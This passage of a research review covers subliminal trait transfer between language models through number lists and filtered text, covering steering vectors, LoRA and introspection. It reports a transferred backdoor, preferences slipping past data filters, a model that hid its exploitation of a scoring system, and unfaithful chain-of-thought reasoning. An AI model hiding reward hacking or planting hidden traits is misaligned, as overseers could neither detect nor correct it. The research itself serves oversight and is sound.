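However, the Pythia lists were too short to have much order. Fine-tuning had taught these teachers to stop early, and at the final checkpoint the ones in this experiment wrote an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per continuation. The synthetic lists had about ten, which gave students more chances to learn the frequencies. When the synthetic continuations had one number, the 62% fell to 29%. Teachers that wrote longer lists also depended less on frequencies, and for twelve of them the synthetic lists retained an average of 11%.

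These results are much easier to reconcile with the shuffling experiments, where the teachers were larger chat models that wrote whole lists. But output length cannot explain all the differences, because the strongest OLMo teachers also wrote mostly single numbers, and number frequencies alone preserved little of their effect. With only one number per continuation, the missing information must lie in how that number relates to the prompt. A separate test on Pythia supports this. Removing the random example numbers from the students' prompts roughly halved transfer, although those examples were the same for biased and unbiased teachers.

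So different models seem to rely on frequencies and context to different degrees. Where frequencies are enough, we can describe the data's contribution fairly compactly, because a table of at most 1,000 frequencies can replace 10,000 lists. But the table does not explain why those frequencies make a particular network prefer dogs.

### Transfer through ordinary text

Traits cross between model families much more readily in ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues gave a Gemma model a positive attitude towards one of four subjects, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and had it answer everyday instructions briefly. They removed answers that mentioned the subject or that another model judged favourable to it. Student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. In one set of tests, a Llama student named Reagan in 74% of answers about its favourites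 and a Qwen student in 96%, while students trained on neutral answers never named him.

The teacher and student did not share an initialization here. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from similar training text, so a choice of words can be associated with the same subject in all of them. In support of this, the effect was stronger when the instructions left more freedom in how to answer, and it persisted after another model paraphrased every answer. The researchers have not identified which features of the text cause the effect.

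Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a mathematical account of how such weak associations could add up. Let $s$ be a system prompt such as "You really love owls", $p$ a user's prompt and $r$ a response. They assume that vectors $\phi$ and $\psi$ exist for which

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

where the brackets stand for a dot product. Comparing this with the case of no system prompt, which they write as $\varnothing$, gives

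$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

Every training example therefore points slightly along or against the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, even if it has nothing to do with owls. In a random collection these contributions largely cancel. But if someone selects 100,000 examples that lean towards owls by an average of one hundredth of a standard deviation, the leanings add up to 1,000 standard deviations, while independent random variation adds up to only about $\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 316$. The effect is spread thinly across the examples, but a single direction describes what they have in common.

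Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to select examples from existing data instead of having a teacher write them. Each example paired a better answer with a worse one. The researchers kept the pairs for which the system prompt most increased the model's relative preference for the better answer. A student could learn to respond in Spanish from a selection that contained no Spanish. The effects also transferred to other model families.

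Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain why the theory allows transfer between different models. It assumes that $\psi$, the representation of prompts and responses, is approximately the same across models. If so, data that point towards owls in one model also do so in another. Successful transfer fits this assumption but does not establish it, and number lists would have to be at least a partial exception. Blank and colleagues similarly attribute weak transfer between models to model-specific components of the teacher's internal direction.

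The obvious objection is that ordinary text can be related to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post on an earlier version of the Gemma experiment, concedes that the method "isn't strictly subliminal" and gives examples that got past the filters. The teacher that favoured the United Kingdom wrote "A grey, tweed cloak" when asked for a metaphor for winter, and the teacher that favoured Catholicism chose gold when asked which colour best describes joy.

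A commenter tested whether a model could identify the hidden subject from the data. Claude Opus 4.5 received an explanation of the experiment and 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, with the most obvious ones removed. It named the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. The test was rough, with only one attempt per dataset in each of two modes, but it shows that some of the meaning was readable. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations also found traces that people and language models could often identify. They cite two other groups that attribute the transfer between families to these traces, and consider their own results consistent with that view.

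Students sometimes acquired a related preference in place of the intended one, such as a preference for Lenin instead of Stalin, or for Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism. This adds only weak evidence that the text conveyed meaning, because Zhao and Zhong also saw related traits appear after training on numbers.

The commenters disagreed about whether the two kinds of transfer have the same mechanism. One side argued that they do, because in both cases many small changes to the weights add up in one direction. The other side replied that the source of the correlation differs. People associate tweed with Britain, so every model trained on enough text will learn the connection, and it should work across models. A link between "087" and owls may exist in only one network, so it should not carry over to others.

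Both can be right, since the same process of adding up small changes could act on either kind of correlation. The weak transfer of number lists between Pythia and OLMo is harder to explain. Unrelated networks may develop a few of the same accidental links, or both models may have learned associations that some numbers have in ordinary text, as 101 does with Dalmatians. Repeating the frequency experiment between unrelated models and checking which numbers have the most influence would help decide between these explanations.

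## What changes inside the student model

Training on the number lists changes the student, and researchers who have its weights can examine that change directly. Blank and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B and a small Gemma model, over half of the acquired trait depended on one steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour in a consistent way when someone adds it to the activations. The change in these models was therefore much simpler than thousands of unrelated small shifts, which would have made trait transmission a diffuse behaviour.

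### One vector in the teacher, one in the student

Blank and colleagues gave the original model the same number prompts twice, once with a system prompt such as "You love cats" and once with a neutral one. They recorded the residual stream $h$ and averaged the difference over many prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \big[\, h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x) \,\big]$$

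For the student, they used the neutral prompt throughout and measured the difference that fine-tuning had made:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \big[\, h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x) \,\big]$$

During training, the student's shift pointed increasingly toward $v_{\text{teacher}}$. Students of a teacher with no preference stayed at a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The vectors for different animals have a lot in common because they all come from number prompts. But after Blank and colleagues subtracted the common part, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was nearly perpendicular to most of the others.

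Two vectors can be similar without causing anything, so the researchers intervened on both.

| Model | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Remove the vector but keep the cat prompt, then train a student on the numbers | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Teacher | Add the vector with no cat prompt, then train a student on the numbers | The student acquires the preference |
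| Original model | Add the student's vector, with no training | The model names cats much more often |
| Trained student | Undo the change along the student's vector | The student loses over half of the preference |

For the last test, they did not set the student's component along the vector to zero, because the original model also has some activity in that direction. They put back the original model's value and left everything perpendicular to the vector alone:

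$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v + (h_{\text{original}} \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v_{\text{student}}$ scaled to length one. Similar tests worked when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and when it had acquired its preference for cats through fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning case, the student's vector alone produced 58% of the preference, and undoing it removed over 80%.

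This is a large compression. A vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, while the LoRA adapter that produced it has about 20 million.

### Which traits transfer

If students learn a vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. For each animal, they added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the original model and counted how often it named the animal, then trained a student in the usual way. The steered model's rate of naming the animal and the student's rate had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Steering worked for peacocks, but that preference transferred only after the researchers trained the student for ten passes through the data instead of two.

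Feng and colleagues later weakened this claim by transferring preferences for frogs and rabbits in the same Qwen model, using a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a higher learning rate. They did not try steering with those animals, so a better estimate of the vector might have worked, or these preferences might not need one. In either case, the steering rate seems to predict which traits transfer easily with certain training settings, but it does not predict which traits can transfer at all.

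### Why imitation would copy a vector

A short calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose the teacher is the original model with a small vector $v$ added at one layer, and the student can change only by adding a vector $u$ at the same place. The student's average loss on the teacher's text then exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v-u)^\top F\,(v-u)$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction in the activations affects the predicted numbers. Training starts at $u = 0$, and gradient descent moves $u$ along $Fv$. This cannot point away from $v$, because $v^\top F v$ is never negative. It is the gradient argument for weights again, applied to activations. It also covers prompted teachers, whose weights never change, as long as a vector is a good stand-in for the prompt.

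The calculation does not require $v$ to mean anything. Blank and colleagues confirmed this by steering teachers with random vectors. Students learned these vectors too, but their behaviour changed recognizably only when the vector already had a recognizable effect. The researchers call the general process steering vector distillation and regard the transfer of a love of cats as a special case.

Real fine-tuning changes weights, which change activations, so the calculation is only a sketch, but Blank and colleagues checked its main part. Compared with ordinary numbers, numbers from a cat-loving teacher produced gradients that pushed the activations slightly towards $v_{\text{teacher}}$.

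### What one vector leaves out

Blank and colleagues do not claim to explain the whole effect. In Qwen, adding the student's vector produced less of a preference for cats than training did, and undoing it left some of the preference. The results were also less clear after ten passes through the data than after two.

The teacher's vector is also an incomplete summary of the prompt. When the researchers added it to the original model at a single position, the model's predictions of the teacher's numbers improved only 32% as much as they did with the full cat prompt. The other 68% may come from other positions or from effects that differ from one list to the next.

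In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe compared students of teachers that had a cat vector added to their activations with students of teachers that had a cat prompt. The students of steered teachers learned a close copy of the vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had added it. The students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they acquired the preference for cats at least as well. The researchers also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers.

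The two groups may disagree partly because they used different measurements. Hadley and Gultepe built their cat vector by comparing the request "Tell me about cats" with the same request for other animals. Blank and colleagues built theirs from the cat-loving system prompt. A student could match the second vector closely without matching the first. The two groups also averaged over different parts of the text, which matters if the student's change is concentrated at a few positions.

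Nief and colleagues switched the student's LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens. Qwen's default system prompt begins "You are Qwen", and switching the adapter on only at the name "Qwen" restored most of the preference. Switching it on everywhere else restored very little. Most of the effect came from MLPs in the first half of the network. When the system prompt was empty, the markers that separate the turns of the conversation played the same role as the name. This explains why students so often lose a preference when the system prompt changes.

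The failed attempt to train a vector is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that for some prompted teachers, the student learns something that no single vector added at every position can reproduce.

More complicated traits are a problem for the one-vector account too. In *Beyond Owls*, teachers learned to compute the outputs of small neural networks with random weights, and students picked up part of the function from filtered data. One student's predictions beat the best linear formula by 0.11 in $R^2$ (the share of variance explained), averaged over four outputs. A fixed vector can bring out behaviour the model already has, such as talking like a cat lover, but it is hard to see how it could contain a new function. These students had an advantage, though, because they trained on the teacher's probabilities and not just its text.

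### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact in their paper's title. They trained students at many LoRA ranks and found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. In Qwen, students named cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, and full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference either. They concluded that the effect is fragile and depends on a lucky choice of settings.

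But they had used the same learning rate at every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. After tuning, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell as the rank rose. When trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

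Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. When they repeated the analysis with the learning rate at which the student best predicted unseen number lists, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but there was little transfer at any rank for owls and dogs. So the trend is real, but a developer who tuned a model normally might see no transfer for some animals.

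Full fine-tuning can also transfer the trait if there is enough data. When Feng and colleagues used 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank they tried worked well for cats. The way the teacher gets its trait also matters. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt used a steering vector to give teachers their preference, and full fine-tuning transferred it. The students' activations changed most at the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher, and the peak moved when they steered at later layers. Feng and colleagues repeated this experiment with three animals and 10,000 lists, and found that transfer hardly depended on LoRA rank and that full fine-tuning worked too.

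The dispute over optimizers has developed in much the same way. To find out why plain gradient descent had failed to transfer the trait in their experiments, Blank and colleagues ran Adam for one pass, saved the step size it computed for each weight, and used those step sizes in plain gradient descent. The trait then transferred. It also transferred when they froze the tenth of the weights with the smallest step sizes, which have the largest gradients, and gave all the others a common step size. This supports their suspicion that Adam helps mainly by keeping a few weights from changing much.

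Other groups have produced the effect without Adam, including Tang, Anand and Paulo with small models. Feng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent needs a much higher learning rate and more varied data. After 4,500 steps, it had transferred the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, while Adam succeeded on the repeated lists. This result has not been reconciled with that of Nief and colleagues, who report that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam with only 10,000 lists.

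LoRA and Adam therefore make transfer much easier, but it is possible without either. Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA was an understandable mistake, since the usual experiments have too little data for it to appear without LoRA.

### Why simpler updates carry the trait

Limiting how a student can change, whether through a low LoRA rank or by other means, can make it more likely to acquire an unrelated preference. Feng and colleagues trained a rank-128 student on 10,000 lists, and it acquired no preference for cats. When they added a penalty that shrinks every adapter weight slightly at each step, the student named the cat in 78% of answers. With a different penalty, which pushes small weights to zero, the figure was 80%.

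Their explanation is that a student can fit the lists in two ways. It can memorize them, which takes more information as the number of lists grows, or it can learn the teacher's general tendency, which takes the same amount however many lists there are. If the tendency amounts to "behave as if told to love cats", learning it may require only a small change to a network that can already respond to such a prompt. Low ranks and penalties make memorizing harder, and more unique lists increase the amount to memorize. Repeating the same lists does neither, and high-rank students that went through 10,000 lists 40 times still showed less of the preference than those that went through 25,800 lists twice.

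This applies the idea of counting bits to training. Under pressure to be brief, the student model uses the short description, which happens to include the cat.

Feng and colleagues tested how simple the updates are by breaking the change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by size. They kept only the largest direction in each matrix and measured the preference again. The effective rank in the table is roughly the number of directions the change is spread over.

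| Student | Effective rank | Preference with the whole update | With the largest direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, LoRA rank 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Owl, LoRA rank 8 | 4.8 | 100% | 99% |
| Owl, LoRA rank 256 | 78.8 | 96% | 28% |
| Owl, full fine-tuning | 1,938 | 86% | 2% |
| Cat, LoRA rank 128, no penalty | 36.6 | 0% | 1% |
| Cat, LoRA rank 128, shrinking penalty | 1.4 | 78% | 72% |

The fully fine-tuned student's update seems diffuse largely because keeping only one of its nearly two thousand directions leaves a very weak change. When the researchers scaled the largest direction up to the strength of the whole update, the preference for owls rose from 2% to 52%. With the eight largest directions it reached 86%, the same as with the whole update, so most of the remainder evidently has little to do with owls.

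These results come from single runs, and "one direction" here means one in each of nearly 200 weight matrices, which takes longer to describe than one vector in the activations. Nief and colleagues also found that the largest direction in each matrix was enough to produce most of the effect at ranks below 64.

If simplicity is the reason, more complicated traits should need higher ranks, and some evidence suggests they do. Feng and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model answer in French when a question contains a woman's name. It transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, and fully reproducing it took about three directions from the teacher's own update. For letter counting, ranks from 1 to 128 worked about equally well. The researchers used only one teacher for each of these traits, so the best rank may reflect how they trained that teacher. The hypothesis is plausible, but it still lacks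 an independent measure of how complicated a trait is.

### Small networks and their output layers

The one-vector account fails in the small digit classifiers that Cloud and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem. When Blank and colleagues let a student change only its biases, the constants added at each layer, its accuracy stayed close to chance. Telling ten digits apart takes more than a constant shift, and Feng and colleagues found that students of these networks improved as the rank increased, up to about 16.

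Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, offer a different short explanation for these networks. The hidden layers turn an image $x$ into a list of 256 numbers, $z(x)$. One output layer, $C$, uses this list to classify digits. Another, $A$, produces the extra outputs that the student learns to match on random noise:

$$A\,z_{\text{student}}(x) \approx A\,z_{\text{teacher}}(x)$$

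Since $A$ is random, each extra output is a random mixture of the 256 numbers. With enough mixtures and enough noise images, the student can most easily match all the teacher's extra outputs by reproducing the teacher's 256 numbers. If the student's $C$ is similar to the teacher's, the student can then classify digits without having trained on any.

On this account, the hidden layers don't need to start from the same weights, and experiments confirmed this. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers, and it still learned to recognize digits if there were enough extra outputs. The student even learned to some extent when it had a different number of layers or was a convolutional network. Replacing $C$ with new random weights reduced accuracy to chance in every case. Replacing $A$ did severe damage that training only partly repaired.

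Students that shared every starting weight with the teacher sometimes failed. When the researchers made the list $z$ very long, the teacher still classified digits well but the student did not, mainly because its copy of $A$ drifted away from the teacher's during training. Students with far too many hidden neurons also did badly, because they fitted the particular noise images instead of the teacher's general response.

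Brockers and colleagues expect the theory to extend to language models, where the output weights for number tokens would act as $A$ and those for animal names as $C$. Because models from one family often arrange their tokens in similar ways, they predict that traits could pass between such models even if the hidden layers differ. The evidence so far is not encouraging. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on numbers from a 7B model that preferred cats, the students' preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points, compared with a gain of 65.7 points for a student of the teacher's own size. Nobody has measured how compatible these models' output layers are, so the theory could still hold, but it does not yet explain what happens in chatbots.

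### From numbers to pictures

A vector that a student adds nearly everywhere should affect more than its answers about animals. Amjith and colleagues, whose students that preferred cats made an image generator draw more cats, looked for this wider effect in a model that processes both text and images. They measured how far a student's activations for unrelated photographs had moved towards those for photographs of its trait. The activations had moved in that direction in 53 of 56 students. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between activations for pictures of the trait and activations for pictures of similar things.

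They then averaged each student's change over the text tokens to get one constant vector and added it to the original model. This moved the activations for images about twice as far as training had. The image generator drew cats 7.2 percentage points more often with the vector added, compared with 5.3 points for the students.

The same experiment gives a reason why colours and art styles hardly appeared in the pictures. The generator draws a crimson dress only if the activations change at the word "dress". A change spread evenly over all the words produces little of the colour, whereas the animal in a picture depends on the whole prompt. A trait can therefore be present in a student without appearing in a particular kind of output.

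Researchers can even read the trait from the weights. Amjith and colleagues scored 12,688 English words by how strongly a student's LoRA update writes in each word's direction. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten".

The vector seems to contain the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. The shift in image activations was about the same whether the teacher loved owls, hated them or just thought about them. Yet in text, students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal, while students of owl-loving teachers did in 9% of answers. This difference must therefore come from something the measure misses.

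### Why those numbers?

For simple preferences, trait transmission is much less diffuse than it first appeared. A vector of a few thousand numbers describes much of the change in the student and predicts the effect of adding or removing it. By the definition of compactness used so far, this is at least a partial compact mechanism.

It does not explain why a teacher with this vector writes 571 where another would write 298. For a small vector $v$, the log-probability of a number $y$ changes by about

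$$v \cdot \nabla_h \log p(y \mid x)$$

The gradient in this formula depends on the list so far and on every layer after the one where the vector enters. Anyone with the weights can calculate it for a given list, but nobody has found a shorter rule that works for every list. The same difficulty applies to the matrix $F$ in the earlier calculation, which guarantees that the student moves towards the vector but has entries that depend on the rest of the network.

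Hadley and Gultepe think there may be no such rule. They compare the teacher to a random network that turns traits into numbers through meaningless connections. Their main evidence is the experiment with noisy weights, in which the preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. This shows that random connections can carry a trait, but not that they carry it in a model without added noise.

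The effects of the connections also can't be completely random. According to the formula, similar vectors change the numbers in similar ways, so teachers with related traits should produce related data. That would help explain why students of a teacher that loved emerald became more likely to say "green". But the link between a vector and its numbers seems specific to each model. Adding OLMo's own vectors for various traits to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same traits wrote.

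Nief and colleagues varied the random seed for generating the number lists separately from the seed for training the student. The seed for the lists explained most of the variation in how strongly a preference transferred. Two sets of lists from the same teacher can therefore differ a lot in their effect, and no one can yet tell by inspection which set will transfer the preference more strongly.

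What the student learned can thus have a short description even when no one can summarize the link between numbers and animals. Researchers could test whether the link depends on the seed by training one small model from several seeds, finding the vector for "cat" in each copy, and listing the numbers that vector makes more likely. If the same numbers came up every time, the training text would probably explain them, and a short account might be possible. If each copy had its own numbers, researchers could identify them only from that copy's weights.

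## What a model's written reasoning can report

If asked why it prefers cats, a student model might well give a fluent answer about soft fur and independence. Researchers found the vector behind such a preference only by comparing the student's activations with the original model's. They would not need access to either model's internals if the student could reliably explain its preference.

### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

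*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. A chain of thought can be unfaithful by giving reasons that played no part in the answer or by leaving out something that did. A model does both if it recommends a flat because it is first on a list but gives the quiet street as its reason.

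The usual test of whether written reasoning is faithful is to change one factor in the prompt and keep everything else the same. If the answer changes, the factor influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In an early version of this test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models chose (A) more often on the next question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

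*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared a model's chains of thought on questions to which it gave opposite answers under two conditions. The researchers removed the passages that attribute the answer to a source and found that the remaining reasoning had an average similarity of 0.784, or 96% of the similarity between chains of thought that reached the same answer. The reasoning hardly changed when the answer reversed, so it is doubtful that the reasoning explains the answer.

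Only GPT-4o showed a reliable drop in similarity when its answer changed, of 0.132, but one of the other models had only three reversals to compare and another had only six. Similarity scores can also miss a reversal, because a single sentence can reverse a conclusion while the rest of a long text stays the same.

These tests work for factors that researchers can add to a prompt or remove from it. A bias in the weights is present whatever the prompt contains, so a comparable test has to change the model. For a student model that prefers cats, researchers could undo the change along its vector, confirm that the answer changes, and check whether the original reasoning mentioned the preference.

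### How a bias can be missing from the text

A chain of thought shows which tokens the model chose, but not how close the alternatives came or what decided the choice. Suppose a model chooses "cat" with a probability of 20%, and fine-tuning adds 1 to the score of "cat". The odds rise by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$, from 0.25 to 0.68, which makes the probability 40%. This bias changes a score when the model picks a word. It need not appear as a statement that the model could read back and repeat, so the reasoning can omit it even if nothing in the network suppresses it.

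Such an omission could easily occur in an experiment by Amjith and colleagues, who showed student models series of nine images in which an animal gradually became clearer. Students named the animal matching their own trait earlier in the series than students with other traits did. A student asked to justify "cat" could point to the ears and whiskers, which are in the picture and probably did influence its answer. But that explanation would leave out why so little evidence was enough.

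The bias can also affect the reasoning itself. A model might write that cats are quiet and independent, then conclude that it likes cats best. Deleting that description might change the conclusion, which would show that the stated reason mattered. But the bias may be why the model wrote about quiet cats and not loyal dogs. The chain of thought would then include a reason that did affect the conclusion, but omit the bias that led the model to write it.

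Reasoning that omits the bias is unfaithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but the model did not necessarily conceal anything. The omission could have at least three causes.

### Omitted, absent or inferred

The model may represent the reason internally but leave it out of its written reasoning. The closest evidence concerns answers rather than reasons. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations. For one multiple-choice question, the probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model then went through all four options three times in writing, with no change in the probe's confidence. It wrote as if the question were open when its activations already pointed to an answer. But the probe could not show why they pointed to B, so the reason may not have been available to report.

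In other cases the model may have no representation of the reason. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one. It had probably learned that description from the many explanations of addition in its training text, separately from learning to add.

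The model clearly uses its method of adding, but that doesn't mean it has a description of the method. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compare this to a distinction in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A bias spread through the weights affects the activations without giving the model a description of the bias. When the answer to a glitch token depends on rounding errors, it is decided by how busy the server is, and the model has no information about that.

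A model can also infer a reason from its own outputs. A student model that has named the cat five times in a conversation could conclude that it likes cats, as any reader could. The conclusion may well be right, but *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does not count this as introspection, because the paper's definition requires the internal state to influence the report by an internal route.

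People make similar inferences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers knew the reasons didn't match the choice only because they had a separate record of it.

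In principle, two interventions distinguish these cases when researchers ask a model directly about the cause of its behaviour.

| Where the report comes from | Change the internal cause, keep the text the same | Change the model's earlier answers in the text |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of the cause | The report changes | Little effect |
| General knowledge, with no representation of the cause | Little effect | Little effect |
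| The model's own outputs | Little effect | The report changes |

### What models can report about their training

There is good evidence that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe dispositions that nobody described to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and these models called themselves risk-seeking when asked. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that models could also state how much weight they had learned to give each attribute of a choice.

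Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined when this ability appears. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, for instance between two washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character ranks options by a hidden formula:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the machine's value on an attribute such as noise or price, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is a randomly chosen weight. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers asked the model to state the weights in a separate conversation, so that it could not work them out from its earlier answers.

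| Model with 32 billion weights | Match between choices and true weights | Match between stated weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns are correlations. At the first checkpoint, the preferences already determined most of the choices, but the model's descriptions barely reflected them. The descriptions became accurate later, although no one had trained the model to give them.

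The difference seems to depend on where in the network the preference is stored. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, the later checkpoint reacted five or six layers earlier than the first checkpoint did. A 14-billion-weight model could not report its preferences when all 40 layers were trained, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports markedly better. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough to be used by the machinery the model already has for putting things into words.

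Researchers compared 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported its preferences accurately and one that didn't, and estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. So a model's preference and its description of that preference can depend mainly on different layers.

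The results come from one narrow task, and only the largest Qwen3 model came to report its trained preferences accurately when researchers trained all the layers. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up with descriptions that tended to be the opposite of their choices. Gemma models gave accurate reports only at 31 billion weights, and did so without the delay.

Most fine-tuned models do not readily describe what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspection Adapters* that Qwen3 models described their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time when asked. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on many models with known behaviours, so that a new model would describe its own behaviours when the adapter was added. The rate rose to 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% for the one with 14 billion weights. The models therefore contained information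 that ordinary questioning had not drawn out.

Even with the adapter, the reports mostly listed behaviours, not the reasons for them. One model had learned to exploit flaws in a system that scores answers, and to hide this. It reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter also produced false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models that did not deliberately underperform, 15.8% of the answers claimed that they did.

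### Accurate reports that are not introspection

A model's self-description can be correct without coming from the state it describes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses the possibility that a model forms a parallel structure that matches the state but does not depend on it. For example, fine-tuning might make a model take risks and, separately, make it more likely to describe itself as a risk-taker.

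Singh and colleagues show how easily researchers can mistake something else for introspection. In one earlier study, a model saw sentences with labels that researchers had calculated from the model's own activations, and it learned to predict the labels for new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings did as well or better, so the task did not require access to the model's internal states. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

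Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Anthropic's Claude models had detected this more often than chance. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards the concept while the activations were left unchanged. The four open models they tested often reported an intervention in this condition, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude model, so the criticism applies to it only by analogy.

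Training a model to introspect can make the problem worse. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports led models to rely on signals that were merely correlated with the internal value they were meant to report. When the researchers instead altered that value during training and required the model to report the altered value, its reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

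*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the wider evidence is mixed. In one study it covers, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Neither result implies that a model could report a bias spread thinly through its weights, which is harder than predicting its own behaviour.

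### Nobody has asked the students why

No published study of trait transmission appears to have prompted the student models to explain their preferences. The standard evaluation, which Blank and colleagues describe, tests what a student prefers but not why.

Some evidence suggests that a student could at least state its preference as a general disposition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* mentions an experiment in which a model that had learned to seek risks through a single steering vector could still describe itself as risk-seeking. Much of a student's preference also depends on one vector. Nief and colleagues found most of the effect in the first half of the network. The 14-billion-weight model in Atkinson and colleagues' study gave accurate reports only when training took place in roughly that same half.

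But the same vector is a reason to distrust the report. Nief and colleagues quote a student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" If the vector makes talk of cats more likely in general, it will also make "I love cats" more likely, whether or not the model has any representation of its own preference. The statement would then be another effect of the bias. It would still pass the first test in the table, because undoing the vector would remove both the preference and the statement.

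Students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as the animal they loved nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers did, so their answers about themselves can be a poor guide to what their teacher passed on. Researchers could usefully compare the two groups by asking both for an explanation at the start of a new conversation, before either has named an animal, to see whether the explanations differ between the groups.

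The closest existing experiment questions the original model, before any training on the numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* replaces the system prompt with 128 artificial token embeddings and adjusts them until the model predicts a teacher's number lists well. It then tells the model to repeat its system prompt. A search keeps the sentences that help the model predict the lists best when they are used as a real system prompt.

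In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the teacher's animal. One prompt recovered from cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". With the recovered prompts, the model named the animal in 88% of answers, compared with 98% for the teacher's real prompt. Seven other search methods never produced the animal's name, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the lists and proposed prompts.

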